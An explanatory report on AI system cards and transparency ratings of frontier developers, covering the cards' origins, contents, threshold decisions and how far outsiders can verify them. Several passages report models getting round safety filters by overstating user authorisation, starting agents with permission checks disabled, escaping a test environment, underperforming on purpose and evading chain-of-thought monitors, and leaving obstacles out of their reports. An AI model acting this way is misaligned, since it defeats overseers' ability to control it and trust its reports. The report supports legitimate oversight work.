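# Transparency ratings of frontier AI developers and the role of system cards

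## What system cards and transparency ratings are

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about a model it is releasing. It describes how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, what it found, and which safeguards it has put in place. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or restricting access to it. This report focuses mainly on system cards from frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

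A transparency rating is a published comparison that scores frontier AI developers, wholly or partly, on what they disclose. University groups, advocacy organisations and small non-profits produce these ratings, and system cards are among their main sources of evidence.

### Why outsiders depend on the developer's own account

Customers can test a released chatbot only with its safeguards switched on, which is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes two versions of the model: an early one that could follow instructions but had few protections, and the one OpenAI launched. Its discussion of risks often relies on the early version, because that version showed what GPT-4 would do with minimal safeguards. Customers never got the early version, but OpenAI chose more than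 50 outside experts to help probe the model and gave them access to early versions.

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested how well a variant of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot repeat this test.

The public knows about some unreleased models only through what the companies and their staff choose to disclose. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame based on reporting by Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. According to employees of the two companies, these models have also been harder to control in internal tests, and some may never be released.

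Several groups need this information and cannot produce it themselves. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists businesses deciding whether they can safely build on a model, academics using one in research, policymakers writing rules, and consumers seeking redress after a harm. It also notes that OpenAI had openly declined to disclose most aspects of GPT-4. The developer holds the model, the test results and the safeguards, and mostly decides how much of this to make public, although some laws now set a minimum.

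### From the model card to the system card

The system card descends from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine learning model should attach a record of one or two pages to it. The paper appeared online in October 2018, but people usually date the model card to 2019 because the paper was presented at a conference that January.

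Their worry was unequal performance. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and with collaborators she went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered faults of this kind only after the products were in use, and the documentation, where there was any, gave little warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections for a card:

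- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups, instruments and conditions that might change performance)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses were the most important part. A developer was to break the results down by group, and then by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Similarly, a model's accuracy can look fine for women and for people with darker skin while the model fails on darker-skinned women.

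The two sample cards in the paper covered narrow tools, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing between models to people who might be affected by a model's output and might want a remedy. The paper said that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and it did not call for companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

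Model cards became common, but their content was uneven. Liang and colleagues analysed some 32,000 of them and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the documentation of five frontier models. They counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and it was often superficial.

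The term "system card" came from Meta. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed documenting the whole system, meaning its components, how they interact and how they use data. The same week, Meta published a pilot card on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why the company went beyond model cards. The same image classifier might be part of a tool that flags harmful content or a recommender that picks posts a user may like. A card about the classifier would cover what it predicts, but not what each product does with the prediction. Meta wanted both experts and non-experts to be able to read system cards. It later released 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram, which it says were meant to help people understand how their choices influence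 what they see. Modern safety reports are also called system cards but have little else in common with Meta's.

OpenAI soon used the name differently. In April 2022 it began a limited preview of DALL·E 2, an image generator (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022), accompanied by a document titled "Risks and Limitations". The AI Incident Database reproduces the document's opening, which introduces a summary of initial findings on potential risks and the measures OpenAI was taking against them. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) shows the card's origins, crediting "the concepts of model cards and system cards" and citing the Mitchell paper, Meta's announcement and the DALL·E 2 document.

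The GPT-4 card of March 2023, about 60 pages long, is the first in a recognisably modern form. In it, OpenAI said that it often analysed the system and not just the model, and that the system included use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card still covered bias and invented facts, but it also covered weapons, cyberattack and what it called risky emergent behaviours. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, served as an external evaluator, meaning a body outside the company that tests the model or reviews the company's tests. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. Tests of this sort, which ask whether a model can help with serious harm, are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Besides asking for whom a model works badly, which had been the main concern of Mitchell and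 colleagues, OpenAI was now asking what a malicious person could do with a model that works well and what the model might do unprompted.

By 2026 system cards had moved further in that direction and grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, runs to 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. OpenAI's cards are shorter. The blogger thezvi, who reviews most of these cards, called one of OpenAI's stingy in *GPT 5.5* after reading Anthropic's. Anthropic's executive summary for Opus 5.5 begins with chemical and biological weapons, then covers the automation of AI research, the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions, and cyberattacks. Bias comes later, in the same paragraph as user wellbeing and ordinary breaches of the usage policy.

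What the document describes has changed too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A card about the model alone would leave out this difference between the two products.

Few customers will read all 232 pages, so the main audience is now probably safety researchers, officials, journalists and the raters. Even they may struggle. Mamirov and colleagues complain that many system cards are too general to act on and that external auditors cannot understand some of them.

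### Five documents that are easy to confuse

Companies use different names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards alongside other safety documents, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Individual companies are not always consistent either. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the company corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page on 6 February, but the entry for 10 February mentions the "Opus 4.5 model card".

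From here on, "model card" means a short document in the form Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and "system card" means the longer safety report, whatever its publisher calls it.

| Document | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is this model for, how well does it perform, and where does it fail? | The sample card for a smile detector |
| System card | What did the developer's safety tests find, and what safeguards surround the released model? | OpenAI's card for GPT-4 |
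| Safety framework | Which capabilities count as dangerous, and what will the company do when a model reaches them? | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Behaviour specification | How does the company intend its models to behave? | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| System prompt | What standing instructions does the model receive before the user's message in this product? | The instructions that ChatGPT receives |

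In its safety framework, a company sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. In the system card, it reports whether a new model has reached one. Anthropic, for example, separates the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from the ability to help make novel ones (CB-2). In the Opus 5.5 card, it judged that the model had the first ability but not the second, and it applied expanded biological safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company placed both models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but only Astra at "High" for AI self-improvement.

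Such a verdict depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The verdict also depends on where the threshold lies, which readers cannot always tell. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

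A behaviour specification describes how a company intends its models to behave. A company may write there that its models should be candid with users, and then find in testing that they are not. Such test results belong in the system card. In the GPT-6.2 card, for example, OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their own work.

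The system prompt is the narrowest of the five and the easiest to change, since a company can rewrite it without retraining anything. The DALL·E 3 card gives a small example of its effect. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to the image generator, and OpenAI scored how closely the rewritten requests matched the behaviour it wanted, chiefly in how they described people. Tuning the system prompt raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the rewritten requests raised it as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. Someone who saw only the system prompt would not have learned the scores or that OpenAI had tried a more effective arrangement.

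### Who rates the companies

The best-known academic rating is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. They scored ten companies on 100 indicators, which are individual items such as whether a company discloses its policy on user data. The main rating from an advocacy organisation is the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. SaferAI, a French research non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard that began as one researcher's project, that of Zach Stein-Perlman.

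Other efforts are newer and more informal. Mamirov and colleagues' AI Transparency Atlas has three language models vote on how completely each developer documents its models. Covering 50 models cost less than three dollars in total. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the labs' documents into trading cards, so visitors can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

### Disclosure is not safety

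A company can disclose everything and be unsafe. It can also be careful and disclose very little.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index deliberately rewards disclosure even when it reveals bad conduct. Stanford HAI explains that a company earns the point if it discloses that it does not pay its workers a living wage, or that its customers are using its model harmfully. On some indicators, a company can also earn the point by withholding the information and justifying that decision. Rishi Bommasani, who led the project, defends this as a division of labour in which researchers make the facts public and regulators and lawmakers, who have real power, decide what must change. The case for transparency ratings therefore depends in large part on whether anyone acts on those facts.

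The Atlas has the same property. Its three language models label each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, so a thorough account of a failed test should score as well as a thorough account of a passed one. The Opus 5.5 card gives an example. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards used in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Publishing this result was good disclosure, but it does not make the model safe. Nor does the result alone show that the released product is unsafe, because the production safeguards might compensate for the low refusal rate.

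Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Meta warned in 2022 that too much detail about a system could help attackers reverse-engineer it. A developer might also decide that a model is too dangerous to release. In that case it may not publish a system card, and the public learns less about that model than about a weaker one on sale. Anthropic covers unreleased models in a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), which it publishes with redactions. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

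An outsider often cannot tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Stanford index, said its rule is that if a rigorous search finds no information on an indicator, the company has not been transparent about it. That rule is fair for scoring transparency. But raters who grade safety itself also work largely from public documents, so a company that doesn't disclose a good practice may lose marks for safety as well.

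## What a system card contains

A system card consists mostly of test results, grouped by type of risk. For the most serious risks, the developer should also show how each result led to a decision about the model. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider can trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to a safeguard, and then to an account of the remaining risk. If a step is missing, Samadi argues, the document may still be candid and useful, but the reader gets a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly reconstruct how the company reached it.

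A system card covers five steps. The developer names a risk, tests the model for it, compares the result with a capability threshold, describes and tests its safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful example because Anthropic concluded that the model had reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next.

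### From a named risk to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation needs a threat model, a description of who might do harm with the AI and how. In its 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it draws on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists to build these models. It looks for scenarios in which the AI could give an attacker a meaningful advantage, leading to severe additional harm. It acknowledges that its estimates of that harm are highly uncertain because there is little history to go on, and it uses them mainly to set priorities.

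Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones, each based on a threat model. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

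The Mythos 5.1 card then describes, over about 16 pages, the tests for each threshold, some run by people and some automated. Two of the automated tests bear on CB-2. In one, the model has to analyse and design RNA sequences. In the other, it has to predict whether altered versions of the protein shell of a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier will package properly. Both tasks resemble legitimate biological research, so they measure skills that a weapons developer would need, and the reader has to infer whether the model could help develop a weapon.

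A score means little unless the reader knows which version of the model produced it and how hard the testers tried. Anthropic says its results come from the final version of the model unless it indicates otherwise. It tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1, which has more safeguards, to show what ordinary users get. A good card would also report the model's tools, number of attempts and computing budget, along with a human expert's score on the same task.

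Companies often omit some of this, and sometimes they omit the result too. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of Anthropic's card from late 2025, thezvi complained that the company described some tests as informative without giving their results. Google's much shorter account of Gemini 3 Pro had the same fault. Companies also use the results for one version of a model to assess another. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) generally treats that model's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra computation running in parallel as it answers. OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the difference could matter. Reusing results is sensible, but extra computation can make a model more capable, so the choice of which tests to repeat affects the conclusions about the Pro version's safety.

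The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. Anthropic probably needed little new evidence to find that Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1. As thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July card, Anthropic treats a new model as having passed any threshold that it already treats earlier models as passing. This is cautious, since a model that reaches the threshold gets stronger safeguards.

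The finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 carries more risk, because a mistake there could leave the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. In the card's summary, Anthropic argues for it roughly as follows:

1. Across the full set of tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.
2. Anthropic had already found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
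4. The weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts, and CB-2 requires that it do so.

The third step doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses, so the argument works only if the remaining ones are disqualifying by themselves. The argument also relies on Anthropic's judgement of the earlier model, Mythos 5.1, which the company held "with some uncertainty". When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it had called the same finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

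Comparing a new model with an older one is most convincing when the new one is plainly weaker. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Opus 5.5 is about level with the model Anthropic compares it to, so the comparison is less convincing. Modest differences between successive releases could also add up to a large change.

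The kind of weakness also matters. According to thezvi, Anthropic said of Opus 5 in July that it checked its own work unproductively and had a poor sense of how much a task required, which led it to over-engineer. If Opus 5.5 has similar weaknesses, better prompts or a competent human supervisor might make up for some of them. Readers could judge this only if they knew in detail what the testers tried to elicit better performance.

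The CB-2 threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help people develop novel weapons, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic narrowed it to models that can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, which is harder to reach. In its safety framework, Anthropic labelled the change a revision, but in the Opus 4.8 card it labelled the change a clarification, and thezvi thinks only the first label is accurate.

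The dispute is about whether world-class expertise is the only bottleneck. If it is, a model that just speeds up the rest of the work adds little danger. If there are other bottlenecks, a model could substantially help a skilled group and still fall short of CB-2. To follow the change, readers also need Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers the updated threshold.

The fourth step concerns safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For Mythos Preview, *CB Threat Models* lists filters that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from those filters, a bounty for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions a verification programme that organisations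 can apply to if the safeguards hinder their biological research.

A good card reports how often the safeguards fail and how often they block legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in extended conversations about biological weapons. Testing whether a model refuses does not show how well the filters around it hold up, so testers need to attack those separately. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, where "jailbreak" means a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It also acknowledges that it has temporarily made its filters stricter while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests they block. Companies are usually vaguer about how the safeguards work. Google lists many layers of protection for Gemini 4 Argon, but thezvi found the account short on detail and attributed this to trade secrets.

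System cards often give the least detail about the decision to release the model. Ideally the company would say what risk remains and what result would have stopped the launch. Google reported that Argon's results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would, "satisfied required launch thresholds", but that statement does not give the thresholds. Anthropic gives more of its reasoning for Opus 5.5, but the card's summary does not specify what score would have counted as CB-2.

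### The other parts of a card

Chemical and biological tests take up only a small part of an Anthropic system card. The table of contents in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to page 210. Excluding the front matter and an appendix, the pages divide roughly as follows.

| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, versions tested, external testing |
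| Tests under the safety framework | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons (16 pages), automation of AI research, risk from misalignment |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of agents, resistance to hidden instructions |
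| Alignment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| General capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, professional work, languages |

The description of the training data takes less than a page. Anthropic lists publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says its web crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may collect and does not access password-protected pages. It names no datasets and gives no quantities.

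Tests of disallowed content measure how a model responds to requests that the company's rules forbid. Anthropic uses single messages and longer conversations, in which a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. It also sends harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused the harmless requests. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful messages, mainly those about illegal substances, and worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

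These scores depend on the setting. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the model without those instructions may therefore see worse behaviour than the website's users do.

In cybersecurity, the product differs even more from the model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Yet anyone can use Opus 5.5, while Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The difference lies in the safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, an older model. The capability scores alone would mislead readers about what a customer can do.

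Another part covers whether AI has begun to automate AI research. Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it can attribute to AI. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no such doubling in its internal measures and judged the model far from able to replace its researchers and engineers. The standard tests have become less useful for this assessment. Reviewing the Opus 5 card, thezvi complained that models now score so close to the maximum on the autonomy tests that Anthropic has to rely on impressions. Besides the scores, the Mythos 5.1 card includes internal measures of how fast work is going and a section on where the model falls short of human researchers.

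Anthropic also brought in METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems perform long, difficult tasks. METR's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) also appears in the card. METR had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public AI research contest and a set of conceptual reasoning problems. It mainly asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

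Anthropic did not pay METR for this work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR says it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any of Anthropic's own thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. That testing supports the technical claim, but it is not an outside ruling on the threshold. Anthropic runs most of the tests in its cards itself, which limits what outsiders can check.

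The alignment tests measure whether the model deceives people, evades oversight or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic mainly uses an automated audit that tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model had the best scores on this audit so far and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

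Monitoring real use can reveal behaviour that simulations miss. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model also started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. An external testing partner also saw the model exploit a security flaw to read files outside its test environment.

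A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations section of the *Risk Report* that this awareness may be more common than it believes. On the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the card gives only an update and the conclusion that the risk is low. Most of the argument for that conclusion is in the *Risk Report*, which sets it out in eight numbered claims, some with several parts.

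Cards differ most in how they treat known limits. According to thezvi's summary, Google's model card for Argon mentions general faults such as invented facts and occasional slowness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card has a similar short paragraph, which refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the rest. Anthropic includes a section on possible blind spots in its behavioural audit.

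Anthropic also reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and uses simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but a test gives little assurance if a score in that range cannot count against the model, so Anthropic needs a better test.

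A card can also change after release. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name and an error in its description of a result. OpenAI (2026) also logs changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra. In late September it added results from updated alignment tests and an appendix on "dots", a new kind of always-on agent built on Astra. Anyone who quotes or scores a card should therefore note the version's date.

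### How other companies present the same information

OpenAI publishes the GPT-6 Astra card as a web document in numbered sections, with the main findings first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven findings, the first of which is that Astra reaches the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then describes its response, including isolating the model more strictly and monitoring everything it does inside the company.

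On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the unfinished model. Before the September release, it also said it planned to give a group of testers the most advanced cyber functions first and expand access for defensive work later. It is easier to see here than in many cards how the threshold led to the release decision, because OpenAI explains why different users get different levels of access.

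Five of the seven findings are improvements or new protections, but the fifth on the list is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checks the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs of misconduct. Astra controls that text better and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

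OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as Sol. However, fewer flags are less reassuring when the model has also become better at hiding misbehaviour.

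Google divides its material between a model card and a safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a model card as a source of essential information on limits, mitigations and safety performance. Google DeepMind explains on its frontier safety page that the full results go into separate safety reports. For Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report.

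The safety report contains new assessments of how far Google DeepMind has automated its own AI research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' alignment. Its main conclusion is that Google cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the company's thresholds for help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons, and a lower-tier threshold for evading human oversight.

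The three companies' verdicts are hard to compare. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having an ability, OpenAI finds that Astra meets a threshold, and Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching one. The thresholds also differ, so readers cannot rank the three models by danger from these statements.

xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the introduction. It organises the card around two kinds of behaviour, malicious use and loss of control, and then tests for dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber capabilities and for harmful manipulation. The headings resemble those of the other companies, but xAI's outline of its assessment omits two important parts of Anthropic's card, the automation of AI research and the welfare of the model.

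Meta's practice has changed. According to Fortune, its 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised both. For its 2026 model, Muse Spark, Meta issued a "Safety & Preparedness Report", which Samadi compares with the other companies' main safety documents.

| Document | Form and length | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|
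| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One report of about 210 pages | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, cyber, harmful requests, agents, alignment, model welfare, general capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Web document with numbered sections, appendices and a log of changes | Cyber, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring of reasoning, hidden instructions, high-risk requests |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Model card of 14 pages and safety report of 217, as counted by thezvi | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment, everyday safety |
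| xAI, Grok 4.20 | One report with numbered sections | Malicious use, loss of control, the same four kinds of weapon, cyber, manipulation |

### Why length is a poor measure of content

Companies' system cards cover different things, so the longest card is not necessarily the most transparent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) broke several companies' documents down by subject. A 17-page card for Google's Gemini 2.5 series had two pages on ordinary safety tests, eight on frontier risks and half a page on external testing. Another company's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations.

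Anthropic's system cards contain much safety material, but also 40 pages of general capability results, many of which could also serve as marketing. There is a case for including these results. In a review of the Opus 4.5 card, thezvi argued that capability bears directly on safety, and that safety tests of frontier capabilities are often credible signs of how capable a model is. That card was 150 pages long but omitted the results of several tests it mentioned.

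A long report can also be hard to use. thezvi welcomed the 217 pages on Argon but found them frustrating, because Google often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. Google also compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some results and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, in such a way that Argon always came out ahead. This was clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a report could give too favourable an impression even if every number in it were accurate.

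METR needs only a few sentences to state how long it had access, how many tasks it used, who could edit the text and which questions it did not try to answer. OpenAI's admission about monitoring takes up a few paragraphs. A reader learns more from either than from several pages of scores without a threshold or a baseline. A better measure than length would be how many of the five steps, from the threat model to the release decision, a reader can follow for each serious risk.

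### A card whose error rates users can act on

In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a much narrower tool, an image classifier that estimates whether a picture shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Classifiers can recognise new images, which hash matching misses, and child-protection organisations and investigators also use them to prioritise cases and identify victims. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, to train and test its classifier on restricted data from past cases.

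The card is close to the original idea of a model card. It covers intended use, categories, data, limitations and performance for different groups. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the 2018 model card proposal, co-wrote an article welcoming it. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

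Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 in the other groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. An average for all images would have hidden this difference, which is the problem Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to expose.

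The card reports recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse. A platform that lowers the score at which it flags an image will usually catch more abuse but also raise more false alarms, and each alarm may require a person to look at a distressing picture. The platform can use the published trade-off to choose a setting that suits its purpose and decide where it needs human reviewers. Developers also learn from the figures where to improve the training data.

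How a company builds a classifier also affects which images the classifier misses. Some developers train on real abuse material, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press explains that the combination can miss images where the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. An organisation that knew the error rates of both kinds of classifier could choose between them or use them together.

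OpenAI had an easier job here than with GPT-6 Astra, because the classifier has one task and each test image has an answer to check against, whereas nobody can directly observe how often a chatbot would help someone build a new biological weapon. But Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other developers of these classifiers do not publish such cards, so a platform worried by the 61.3% figure cannot know whether a rival product does better.

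## Whether outsiders can check the reported safety tests

Because outsiders can rarely repeat the safety tests in a system card, they have to judge each test from the company's description of it.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

To judge a test of a dangerous capability, readers need to know which real threat it represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a good description, in which a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and its main obstacle is laboratory technique. A test in which the model has to work out why an experiment failed is clearly relevant to that threat, and much more informative than a quiz on textbook biology.

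Sample questions show how hard a test is and which skill it requires. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that readers cannot tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or reason through a plan.

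The answer format can also affect the results. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires the model to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

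A low score may reflect active safeguards or testing that failed to draw out the model's abilities, rather than a lack of ability, so a card should state exactly which version the company tested and how. Small errors in these details can mislead readers. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and corrected it six days later because one section gave a limit of one million tokens (short pieces of text) when the budget had been unlimited.

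Readers also need something to compare the score with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference could have been within the margin of error. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model. Still, the results look far more serious next to the human scores than they did in Google's chart.

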